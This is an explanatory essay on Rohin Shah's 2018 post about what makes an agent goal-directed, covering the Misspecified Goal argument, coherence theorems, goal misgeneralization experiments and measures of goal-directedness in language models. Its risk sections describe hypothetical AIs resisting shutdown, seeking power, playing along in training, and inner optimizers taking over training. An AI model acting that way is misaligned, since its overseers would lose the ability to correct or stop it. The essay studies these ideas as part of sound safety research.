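# Rohin Shah's "Intuitions about goal-directed behavior" and what makes an agent goal-directed

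## The AI risk argument behind the question

Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) is a short essay on what people mean when they call an agent goal-directed. An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a person, a chess program, or a robot. Researchers who worry about advanced AI often predict a system's behavior from its goals, but in 2018 they had no agreed account of what it takes for a system to have a goal. Shah's informal answer was that an agent is goal-directed if an observer can predict its behavior in new situations by asking what would best achieve some goal. He wanted an answer because one common argument for AI risk depends on the assumption that a very intelligent AI will have goals, and he thought this assumption needed its own support.

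### Shah and the Value Learning sequence

Shah published the essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, and on its sister site LessWrong, which dates it 1 December 2018. He was then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where he says he worked on systems that learn to help a person without knowing at first what the person wants. The same year he started the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly summary of new research. He now leads Google DeepMind's AGI (artificial general intelligence) safety and alignment team. In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he called catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to justify a lot of work, though he does not expect it by default.

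The essay belongs to *Value Learning*, a sequence of posts that Shah assembled, partly from other people's writing. The first part examines "ambitious value learning", the plan of inferring a complete description of what people value from their behavior and then having an AI maximize it. According to the posts, which include one titled "Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…", this plan is very hard because behavior reveals a person's values only to someone who already knows how that person's choices relate to their preferences. A man who loses at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well, and his moves alone don't show which.

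How much this difficulty matters depends on whether there is an alternative. Garriga Alonso (2019), in "Ambitious Value Learning", an announcement for a Cambridge reading group, wrote that for anyone who pictures AI as pursuing long-term goals, this plan is almost the only way to solve the problem. The second part of the sequence, "Goals vs Utility Functions", therefore re-examines that picture of AI. "Intuitions about goal-directed behavior" opens this part and lays the conceptual groundwork. "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior" followed two days later and makes the main negative claim. Two more posts, "Will humans build goal-directed agents?" and "AI safety without goal-directed behavior", followed in January 2019.

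### The Misspecified Goal argument

Shah gives the argument he has in mind a name, the Misspecified Goal argument, and states it in a single sentence. Taken apart, it runs like this:

1. A very intelligent AI system has long-term goals.
2. Being very intelligent, it can make long-term plans that achieve them.
3. Its goals differ, at least slightly, from what people want it to aim for.
4. The plan that best serves a slightly wrong goal can be very bad by the standard of the right one, so the system ends up working against us.

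The fourth premise is the most dramatic. Suppose a hospital wants its patients to be free of pain and builds a system whose goal is that as few patients as possible report pain. Many ordinary plans serve both aims, but a strong enough planner will find plans that reduce reports without reducing pain, such as making it hard for patients to report anything. The staff will then try to correct the system or switch it off, and it can't reduce reports once it is off. Staying on and acquiring resources are instrumental subgoals, meaning they are useful for almost any goal, so the system has reason to pursue them even if it doesn't dislike anyone.

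Shah's third premise is conditional, saying that trouble follows *if* the goals are even slightly wrong. The first half of the sequence gives a reason to think they would be. The second premise is close to a definition of "very intelligent". The first premise, that such systems have goals, is the one at issue in everything that follows. Shah's sentence never gives it a separate clause and only implies it with the words "their goals", as if intelligence and having goals came together. Shah also describes the worry as one about long-term goal-directed behavior. The qualifier "long-term" matters because a system whose only aim expires in a minute has little use for a plan to gather resources over years.

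In the comments, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, asked for a citation for the argument. Shah had looked briefly and found no good one, but he had talked with many people who seemed to believe it. He would assume by default that it was the main reason for concern among people who shared the outlook of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, but didn't work there. He was unsure about MIRI's own staff. These conversations are weak evidence of what anyone had argued in print, so the argument is best read as Shah's reconstruction of something people said to each other.

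In his reply to Dai, Shah said the essay was meant to clarify the argument, not to argue against it. He accepts the argument if the AI has goals. He also thought well of Dai's version, which starts from people's reasons for building goal-directed agents, but left discussing it to a later post. So Shah and the people he was answering agreed about what a powerful system with a bad goal would do, though they may have disagreed about how anyone knows that the system will have a goal.

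### Utility functions and coherence

One argument that intelligence leads to goals uses decision theory and relies on three terms. The *world state* is the state of the world at one moment. For example, an agent trading at a fruit stall holds an apple and a dollar. The *history* is the whole sequence of observations and actions up to that moment, including how the agent got the apple. Different histories can lead to the same world state. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in every situation it could meet, including situations that never come up.

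A *utility function* gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, works through an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Let an apple be worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers the agent a gamble in exchange for its apple: on heads it gets one orange, on tails three plums. The *expected utility* of the gamble is the average of the two utilities, each weighted by its probability:

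0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75

Keeping the apple is worth 1, so the agent should trade. This case is easy because the agent prefers either prize to an apple. If the prize for tails is only a single plum, the average drops to 1.25. The agent should still trade, although half the time it will end up with something it likes less than the apple. An *expected utility maximizer* is an agent whose choices an observer can describe as always picking the action with the highest expected utility. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling all the numbers or adding a million to each leaves every choice the same.

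Yudkowsky argues that an agent whose choices don't fit this pattern will make itself worse off by its own standards. His first example uses pizza toppings, but the argument works equally well with fruit. Suppose an agent prefers oranges to apples, plums to oranges, and apples to plums, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. It starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for an orange, another to swap the orange for a plum, and a third to swap the plum for an apple. It now has an apple again and three cents less. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to assign the orange a higher number than the apple, the plum a higher number than the orange, and the apple a higher number than the plum.

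The agent has followed what Yudkowsky calls a dominated strategy, because refusing every trade would have left it strictly better off. A *coherence argument* generalizes the point. If an agent's choices fit no utility function, it will follow some strategy that is worse by its own standards than another it could have followed. Any of the six non-circular rankings of the three fruits would keep the agent from losing pennies this way, so the example doesn't show which fruit is best.

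John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem in this area, which concerns preferences among lotteries, or gambles with known probabilities. If an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), then there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility.

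Yudkowsky warns against reading too much psychology into such results. He imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as he can. A liver transplant would save one life for $1 million; a dialysis machine would save three for $100,000. If Robert does save as many lives as the money allows, he will seem to have put a consistent price on a life (leaving aside options that exceed his remaining budget), though he may never have thought of one. If he takes every option below $500,000 a life, refuses every option above $600,000, and meets none in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well. An observer can infer such a price from Robert's behavior, but the theorem doesn't establish how he thinks.

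Yudkowsky extends the argument to AI in a caveat. Perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so real agents will fall short of it. But if a machine is much more capable than people, he argues, they may be unable to spot where it falls short, so it will look coherent to them. Someone who accepts this may think it establishes the first premise of the Misspecified Goal argument, reasoning that very intelligent systems look like expected utility maximizers, a utility function sounds much like a goal, and so very intelligent systems have goals. Whether the last step holds depends on what a goal is.

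### Two definitions that Shah finds wanting

Shah thinks that an agent is usually goal-directed if it searches over its possible actions and picks the one that scores best on some measure of "goodness", as a chess program does when it examines possible moves and plays the one it rates highest. The most natural definition of goal-directedness is based on this internal process, but Shah thinks that search is neither sufficient nor necessary.

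Shah argues that searching over actions and maximizing a score isn't sufficient for goal-directedness. His example is an agent that selects actions beginning with the letter "A". Given the options "advance", "retreat" and "wait", it scores each by its first letter and advances. It has searched and maximized, but it isn't trying to bring about any result in the world. If the list were translated into another language, it might do something else.

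Shah's original wording made search a sufficient condition for goal-directedness. He changed it after a commenter pointed out that it would include approval-directed agents, which choose whatever action they expect an overseer to approve of most. Shah did not want to count these as goal-directed. Another commenter thought this exclusion was ad hoc and asked why "do what this other agent likes" isn't a goal. Shah later more or less agreed. He wrote that he would no longer call such an agent "not goal-directed", but that he still saw an important difference when an agent pursues somebody else's goals.

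After that concession, the argument rests mostly on the "A" agent. The same commenter replied that this example depends on what the actions are called, so a definition could forbid measures of goodness that depend on names. That would rule out the "A" agent, but not obviously an agent that gives one point to each movement on a fixed list and none to any other, since the list can refer to the movements themselves. That agent also searches and maximizes, and it seems no more goal-directed than a music box. To exclude it, a definition would have to say which measures count as goals, which is the original question.

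Shah uses people as a counterexample to the idea that an agent must have an internal goal to be goal-directed. Many humans are goal-directed, but he holds that they have no goal "baked into the brain" that they use to choose their actions. He asserts this in one sentence and cites no neuroscience. Still, the claim is modest, because Shah can grant that people compare options when they plan a trip or a career. He denies only that they have a stored measure that ranks all their actions, as a chess program does. If he is right, a definition that requires such a measure would exclude the goal-directed agents we know best.

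The second definition counts behavior as goal-directed if an observer can model it as maximizing expected utility for some utility function, whatever the agent's internal workings. Unlike the first definition, it includes people, at least when they are consistent, and it would connect goals directly to the coherence arguments. Shah also wants to avoid assuming at the outset that an agent has a preference ordering, as talk of optimization usually does. He objects that the definition is too broad. His next post shows that, with enough freedom in choosing the utility function, it fits every policy, including the "A" agent's.

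## Predicting what an agent does in new situations

Shah himself proposes looking at what an agent does when its circumstances change. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, he compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One takes in the board and the rules and works out its best move using a method called minimax. The other takes in only the board and looks up its move in a table with an entry for every position. If the table's maker copied minimax's choices into it, the two programs will play every ordinary game identically.

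### Tic-tac-toe with the rule reversed

Minimax chooses a move by assuming that the opponent will reply as well as possible. The program follows every line of play to the end of the game and scores the result as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, or −1 for a loss. It then works backward from these scores, choosing the highest-scoring move on its own turns and assuming the opponent will choose the lowest-scoring one on theirs.

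Shah then reverses the rule, so that anyone who gets three in a row loses. Consider this position, with X to move:

```
X  X  .
O  O  .
O  X  .
```

O has just taken the center to block the middle column but couldn't also block the top row. Under the ordinary rule, X wins by taking the top right square, so the table lists that move. The table doesn't change when the rule is reversed, so the table player completes the row and loses.

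The minimax player, X, compares three moves. Top right loses at once, so it scores −1. If X takes the middle right, O can reply at the bottom right, forcing X to complete a row at the top right and lose. Minimax assumes that O will make this reply, so middle right also scores −1. If X takes the bottom right, O loses either way, by completing a diagonal at the top right or the middle row at the middle right. This move scores +1, so the minimax player chooses it.

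Shah concludes that the minimax player looks as if it is trying to win and the table player doesn't. They differ partly because he gives the new rules only to the minimax player. A minimax program with the old winning condition built in would have completed the top row too. An observer might then say that it had been trying to get three in a row all along, which in ordinary games is the same as trying to win.

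Shah draws his criterion from this case. An agent is goal-directed if there is some goal that lets an observer predict what it will do in new circumstances. As worded, the criterion requires one goal that holds across circumstances. A later dialogue, *Context-dependent consequentialism*, distinguishes this from a looser notion, in which a system can work capably toward goals but the context determines which goal it pursues, if any.

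The argument for AI risk depends on predicting what an agent will do in new situations. Suppose a robot has fetched coffee every morning for a year, and then somebody reaches for its off switch for the first time. An observer who thinks the robot's goal is to fetch coffee will expect it to do whatever best achieves that goal. Since it can't fetch coffee while it is off, the observer will predict that it resists. An observer who thinks the robot only has coffee-fetching habits has no reason to predict resistance.

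### Which goals count

The criterion needs some limit on what counts as a goal. Otherwise every agent would meet it, because every agent follows some policy, and the goal of following that policy predicts its actions perfectly. For example, "follow this table" predicts all of the table player's moves, including the losing one above. Shah therefore excludes goals of the form "follow this exact policy", along with "pick actions that start with the letter A". He thinks something like human well-being should count, but admits that he has no theory that separates these cases.

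Shah calls the table player's supposed goal weird and complicated, which suggests a limit on description length. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* gives this some support, since writing out a large enough table takes a longer program than computing the same function. But a tic-tac-toe table isn't very big, as Shah remarked, and a length limit would not exclude the "A" agent, whose rule is far shorter than any account of human well-being. The ban on criteria that depend on names would exclude that agent, but the rule "always turn left" would still pass both tests.

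Another commenter, drawing on *GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay about consciousness and giant lookup tables, suggested that goal-directed behavior went into creating the table, or even into specifying it. Shah agreed that some goal or desire must pick out this behavior from all the possible ones, but added that it needn't be inside the AI or be long-term. The reversed rule supports this, because the old table will keep losing until a maker who still wants to win computes a new one.

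### Agents that serve someone else's goal

Whether "do what this other agent wants" counts as a goal is harder to decide. Shah's example is an assistant that imitates him, pursuing X until he switches to Y, then pursuing Y. An observer who thought the assistant's goal was X will predict wrongly after the switch, but one who thought its goal was "whatever Shah wants" will predict correctly both before and after. So the assistant has a goal under a literal reading of the criterion.

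Shah's intuition was that this agent is still less goal-directed than one that simply wants X. It wouldn't have all the usual instrumental subgoals, and in particular it would have little reason to stop him from changing his mind. He wondered whether "goal-directed" was the wrong word for the property he meant.

The example works only if the assistant keeps learning. A commenter pointed out that a network whose training ended while Shah was pursuing X would probably keep pursuing X, and Shah accepted this. A more basic objection was that, to predict what a goal-directed person would do in a situation the imitator has never seen, an imitator seemingly has to do the same kind of reasoning as the person, and so become goal-directed itself.

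In a later exchange under "AI safety without goal-directed behavior", Shah said that an agent that maximizes a known utility function is clearly goal-directed and a system that maximizes no simple utility function is not. He placed agents that are unsure of their utility function and learn about it from people between the two, and found it unclear whether they are goal-directed. Steven Byrnes, a commenter, compared an AI that studies its overseer to help her achieve her goals with one that studies a racecar to make it go faster. He saw no fundamental difference between them, though he thought it very important in practice that helping the overseer doesn't seem to produce dangerous subgoals. Shah said this was basically right, in line with his later change of mind about approval-directed agents.

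Byrnes also asked how anyone could make sure that an AI had learned the goal "the human gets what they want", and not a proxy that differs from it in unfamiliar conditions. Shah thought this was a reasonable criticism. He considered it quite likely that the AI's method of inferring preferences from behavior would be inaccurate, in which case it would learn some other goal and the result could be catastrophic.

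### Power as a consequence

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah expects an agent with a long-term goal to want power and resources, and probably to try to make itself more intelligent. Although the worry is about AI that gathers power, he treats this behavior as a consequence of goal-directedness and not its defining characteristic, because power helps with a wide variety of goals and so doesn't reflect any particular one. The minimax player is an example of a goal-directed agent that doesn't gather power, since it passes the prediction test but tic-tac-toe offers nothing to acquire.

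Power still matters to the risk argument, because an AI would probably have to accumulate a good deal of it before causing a catastrophe. Shah found this idea most useful for thinking about inner optimizers. These are programs that a training process finds while searching for good behavior, and they optimize for something related but not identical to the intended measure. The training process still controls such a program, so the program probably can't do major harm unless it takes over that process, and taking over sounds a lot like accumulating power.

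### What trained agents pursue when conditions change

Shah wrote in 2018 that existing AI systems were particularly bad at generalizing to new situations, unlike the agents his criterion describes. A system that generalizes badly will mostly just break in unfamiliar conditions. Researchers have since found trained systems that stay competent in new conditions but pursue something their designers didn't intend. Shah suggested the name for this, *goal misgeneralization*.

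An early demonstration used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dealt with the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

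"Move right" predicts this behavior well, while "get the coin" does not. "Go to the wall" might also predict it, so the researchers built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent reached that wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. "Move right" still isn't a perfect description, because the agents missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if they couldn't see it. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results.

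*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) offered a definition that applies to any learning system. Behavior is consistent with a goal in a given setting if an observer can view it as performing some task well there, without further tuning. The system needn't represent the goal internally or "desire" anything. This is close to the 2018 criterion, except that goals are now defined relative to a setting, so behavior in training may be consistent with several goals that require different behavior in later settings. For its examples, the paper also required a "non-trivial" task on which the system scores nearly as well as possible. That would exclude many silly goals, though it leaves open which tasks are trivial.

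In one of those examples, an agent had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent still followed it and did far worse than it would have by moving at random, although it could observe the penalties it was collecting. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Only the first case is goal misgeneralization, because "follow the partner" still predicts what the agent does there.

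A language-model example is less clear-cut. Researchers gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating arithmetic expressions, each with exactly two unknowns for the model to ask about. Gopher also coped with expressions that had one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked what 6 was. The researchers describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering, but someone thinking of the table player might call this a habit.

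These experiments show that a goal can predict behavior in new conditions, but the researchers had to see the behavior before they knew which goal to use. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account shows training could produce either the intended goal or a wrong one, but doesn't predict which. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) identifies the dangerous case as one where training situations hardly ever distinguish the true goal from a proxy but later situations nearly always do.

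More recent work aims to predict how agents will behave in new situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 small agents to find objects in mazes, such as a red cross or a black ring. Twelve learned to seek one object, and the other 96 learned to seek one and were then trained on a second goal. Each training maze held only one object, so training didn't determine what an agent should do when it had a choice. The researchers then gave each agent all 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects, running each pair 100 times. Some of these objects had a color or shape that no training goal had.

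If an agent has consistent preferences among these objects, one list of scores should account for its choices. Brown and Young assumed that the chance of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two objects have equal scores, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing either one, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring object about an 88% chance. No list of scores would fit an agent with circular preferences, like the fruit trader who kept losing pennies. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, the agent more often chose the object with the higher score, while guessing would be right about half the time.

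That is far from simply breaking, but the observer had already watched the agent choose among the same objects in other pairings. Brown and Young also tried the harder task of predicting preferences from an agent's training history alone. They fitted a simple model to agents with one stage of training, and it predicted the preferences of agents with two. Values that an agent learned in its first stage tended to persist after the second, so an agent does not necessarily pursue only what it trained on last.

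The agents' choices generally depended more on an object's shape than its color. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a similar maze test, where an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So there may be no general rule about which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one training run per agent, all in mazes, so their accuracy figure shouldn't be applied to large language models.

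### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 post that links to Shah's, applies similar ideas to more capable systems. The post defines a motivation as a pattern of computation that favors actions predicted to lead to a particular result. Like Shah's criterion, this definition is meant to predict what the AI will do, and the post doesn't claim that anything inside the AI is structured like a motivation.

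The definition is deliberately much broader than Shah's. A motivation can be as small as wanting a closing bracket after every opening one, and the author says that having motivations doesn't make an AI goal-directed in the intuitive sense. In a footnote, the author concedes that the definition can fit any behavior, because X can be defined for each context as the action the AI in fact takes. Shah excluded "follow this exact policy" to keep his criterion from becoming empty. The author allows such descriptions in order to cover goal-directed and other behavior within one framework.

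This framework focuses on which motivations training favors. An AI might do well in training because it wants reward, because it has a long-term goal and plays along to gain power later, or because it has a patchwork of narrow drives that happen to suit its training tasks. A follow-up from May 2026, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says that very similar behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes once the AI is in use, much as the two tic-tac-toe players behave differently only when the rule changes. The author can say little about what an AI that plays along would ultimately want, but expects it to seek long-term power as an instrumental subgoal. The follow-up also acknowledges a large omission, the effect of an AI's own reflection on its motivations, which might be the dominant influence.

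The author does give a reason to expect broad motivations. An AI with a patchwork of drives does badly when it meets a new training task that none of them suits, even though it knows what would earn reward there. Training will then strengthen motivations that work across many tasks. This gives the first premise of the Misspecified Goal argument some support that doesn't rely on coherence, but the support depends on how varied the training is. Developers might use only a handful of kinds of reward, and the author finds it highly plausible that a patchwork would then be enough. In that case, the AI's behavior in new situations might not be particularly goal-directed.

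## Whether the goal is in the agent or in our explanation

People may describe a system by a goal because the goal predicts it well, or because they have no other description. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* discusses the second possibility in a "somewhat cynical" account of the word "intelligent". On this account, people call an agent intelligent when they can't see how they would get the same results with the same resources. They don't know how it works, so they predict it by asking what something that wanted those results would do. The agent seems less intelligent once somebody explains its method, as when a person who can name the weekday of any date shows how the trick is done.

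### What a mechanism predicts and a goal doesn't

Shah uses evolution as an example. Before anyone understood natural selection, people inferred an intelligent designer from the complexity of living things. An observer can still describe evolution as optimizing reproductive fitness, but that description gives no timescale, unlike the theory of natural selection. If soot blackens the trees where a population of pale moths lives, the description predicts that the moths will get darker. A biologist who knows how common the dark variety is, and how much more often birds catch the pale one, can also estimate how many generations this will take.

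Knowing a system's mechanism can also reveal where it will fail. OpenAI Five learned to play the team video game Dota 2 by self-play, which means playing against copies of itself, so it had no experience of tactics the copies never used. Shah's example is standing still to turn invisible. Someone who knows about the training can predict that the system will probably handle this tactic badly, while someone who knows only that it is trying to win, and is good at it, would expect it to cope with whatever an opponent tried.

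The statement that a powerful AI pursues a goal can mean two things. It may be a claim about the agent, that assuming the goal gives precise and accurate predictions of what it will do in new situations. Or it may be a claim about our ignorance, that assuming the goal gives a model that isn't very accurate, but we know too little to have a better one.

Whether the goal is in the agent or in our explanation hardly matters in familiar conditions. If the owner of a robot vacuum doesn't know how it works, "it wants a clean floor" is a decent guide to what it will do tomorrow, but a poor reason to expect it to lock the dog out of the house. A machine that turns at random whenever it hits a wall would clean the same floor and never do anything about the dog. The Misspecified Goal argument relies on predictions about situations far from anything observed. If the goal is only a default model, Shah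 says, the argument applies that model to extreme scenarios where its user should be much more uncertain. The argument would also make power-seeking part of the definition of intelligence, although an intelligent agent that doesn't accumulate power is possible in principle.

Shah does not think anyone would endorse the argument in this form. He suggests only that some of its appeal may come from the habit of treating "pursuing a goal" as the default model for anything that does interesting things. Being unable to predict an AI's behavior does not show that the AI is safe either, because it leaves catastrophe possible, so this ignorance may justify caution but not a confident forecast.

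### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, an observer applies the laws of physics to the computer's circuits. From the *design stance*, the observer assumes that each part does its job and follows the program. From the *intentional stance*, the observer assumes that the machine has certain goals and information and asks which move would be most rational. The best programs of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to ask what a good player would do.

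Dennett called predictions based on a system's supposed goals "very precarious". They depend on the assumption that the system's design is optimal, so anyone relying on them would miss its weaknesses, including those of OpenAI Five. He also wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it, which sounds like a claim about the observer.

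Ten years later, in *True Believers* (1981), Dennett discouraged that interpretation. He held that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about whether it succeeds are "perfectly objective". His example was the lectern in his lecture room. We can predict its behavior perfectly by supposing that it believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. But we already knew that it would stay put, and we chose the beliefs and desires to match. Dennett disqualified the lectern because the stance adds no predictive power. The same reasoning disqualifies the goal "follow this exact policy".

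Dennett then considers an objection he credits to Robert Nozick, which imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They would understand people as well as engineers understand thermostats. Dennett replies that they would still miss something real. A human who overhears Mrs. Gardner on the telephone, asking someone to bring wine home for dinner with the boss, can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by tracking the car through every intersection, and cannot explain how the human did it.

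If Dennett is right, a system doesn't lose its goal when we get a better model of it. A programmer who understands every line of the minimax player's code can still predict what it will do when the rule changes by assuming it is trying to win. Shah's two readings therefore differ in how accurate the goal model is, regardless of whether anyone also has a mechanistic model. So the fact that people stop calling a thing intelligent once they understand it is weak evidence that it never had a goal.

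But Dennett's standard for a useful prediction can be very low. He applies the stance to clams, thermostats and even lightning. An electrician told him that lightning always "wants" to find the best way to ground. Thinking of it this way helped the electrician protect a water pump, but it would not help anyone predict behavior unrelated to reaching the ground. An argument about AI depends on a goal model that stays accurate far outside the situations that suggested it.

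### Fernandez's proposal

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez (2019) tried to say when a goal is the right explanation. He accepted that every behavior fits some utility function, but argued that what matters is whether it is a good idea to model a system as an expected utility maximizer.

He uses Shah's example of a robot that just twitches. A simple program could predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world, work out what would follow from each possible movement, and pick the movement that best serves a utility function tailored to the twitching. The second program is longer but predicts nothing more, so the robot isn't goal-directed. By contrast, someone trying to predict a chess program's moves does better to think about how it could win than to calculate its steps by hand.

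Fernandez draws two definitions from this. A system *seems* goal-directed to you if your best way of predicting it is to model it as a utility maximizer. It *is* goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behavior models it that way. Switching programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed constant, the length of a translator between the languages. He thinks most systems more intelligent than their observer will seem goal-directed, but leaves the argument to another post.

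Shah replied that he had suggested something similar in his 2018 essay. He thought the idea important for explaining why people call things goal-directed, but rejected it as an argument for AI risk because "it proves too much". Many of his relatives frequently anthropomorphize their laptops, and people without technical knowledge may have no better way to model a laptop than to think of it as having a goal. The argument would then imply that they should worry about their laptops taking over the world.

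This is a good objection to the definition of *seeming* goal-directed, which depends on what the observer knows. It doesn't obviously affect the other definition, since the length of a program doesn't depend on the observer. But that definition is hard to apply in practice because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. A commenter also pointed out that checking whether a proposed AI is best modeled as a utility maximizer requires working out its behavior first. Anyone who could do that could probably check directly whether it would deceive people. Another commenter noted that a mouse should count as goal-directed but not as dangerous, so the strength of the optimizer in the best model matters too.

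### Scoring how well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. An agent scores high for a utility function if we can predict its actions much better by assuming it optimizes that function than by guessing at random.

Consider a mouse with cheese on one side, left or right at random. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. To allow for imperfect mice, the model has an adjustable number β that represents how reliably the mouse acts on its preference:

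P(toward cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it almost always gets the cheese. The researchers choose the β that best predicts the real mouse. If the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best choice is about 0.69, which makes the model predict 80% too. They then take the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the mouse's actual moves, and subtract the figure for a coin flip:

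model: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

coin flip: ln 0.5 = −0.69

MEG = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because that behavior is just as unlikely to happen by chance. Doubling the utilities does not change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions.

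When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a chosen set of utility functions for the one that gives the highest goal-directedness score. These functions can't be defined over the agent's own actions, or every deterministic policy would get the maximum score, just as the lectern fits the desire invented for it. They say there is little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes for the same reason.

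The choice of set can make a large difference. In one experiment, an agent crossed a small grid next to a cliff, making a random move 10% of the time. It scored 2.4 for the environment's actual reward, but 26.1 for a better-fitting utility function found with a neural network. With 50% random moves, the scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9. Easy goals also tend to score lower, because an agent can reach them by luck. For an optimal agent, widening the target from one square to three lowered the score for the actual reward from 37.8 to 16.8.

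MEG only covers the conditions under which it is measured. The two tic-tac-toe players, for example, would get identical scores until the rule changed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the general limitation and suggest measuring behavior after interventions in the environment, but leave this for later work. For now, a high score shows that a goal predicts an agent's current behavior well, but not that it will keep doing so if conditions change.

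### Whether language models use what they can do

Another difficulty is that an agent may do badly at a goal because it lacks ability, not because it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, with Shah among the co-authors, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure is:

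GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model must build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and they would average 17 cm if it measured as carefully as it can. Its score is its actual gain over random divided by the gain it is capable of, or 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A model with poor measuring skills can still score 1 if it does its best.

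To estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities, the researchers tested each skill separately and then simulated an agent that applied all of them. They gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic four main tasks with three, four or five blocks, and ran each setting 30 times. In the first task, the models picked the two tallest blocks using noisy measurements, which they could repeat freely. In the second, they knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In the third, they had to build those towers while a fifth of their actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted them. The last task combined all of this, with the heights hidden again.

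No model was clearly fully goal-directed on the two tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a worse tower than it could have. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something about the models and not just one puzzle.

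These models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The method also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that training may have given a model other aims, such as keeping its answers short, that compete with careful measuring. A model could get a low score because it was pursuing one of those aims very effectively. This is the important case for the Misspecified Goal argument, and the test isn't designed to detect it.

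### Comparing actions with decoded beliefs

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both a model's behavior and its internals. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, move to a goal square on grids it could see in full. They ran ten attempts on each of 300 random grids, which ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from no internal walls to a full maze. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was aiming for the goal and not following a habit like "go right".

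A useless key did distract the model. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. After the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. We can predict nearly all its moves here by assuming that its goal is to reach the goal square, but a guess about its training history explains the mistakes better, much as with OpenAI Five.

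The researchers also trained a small neural network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified around 70% of the squares correctly. They then treated the reconstructed map as the model's beliefs and checked whether each move was optimal on it. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on this map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed one, so the model may often have been moving sensibly toward the place where it represented the goal.

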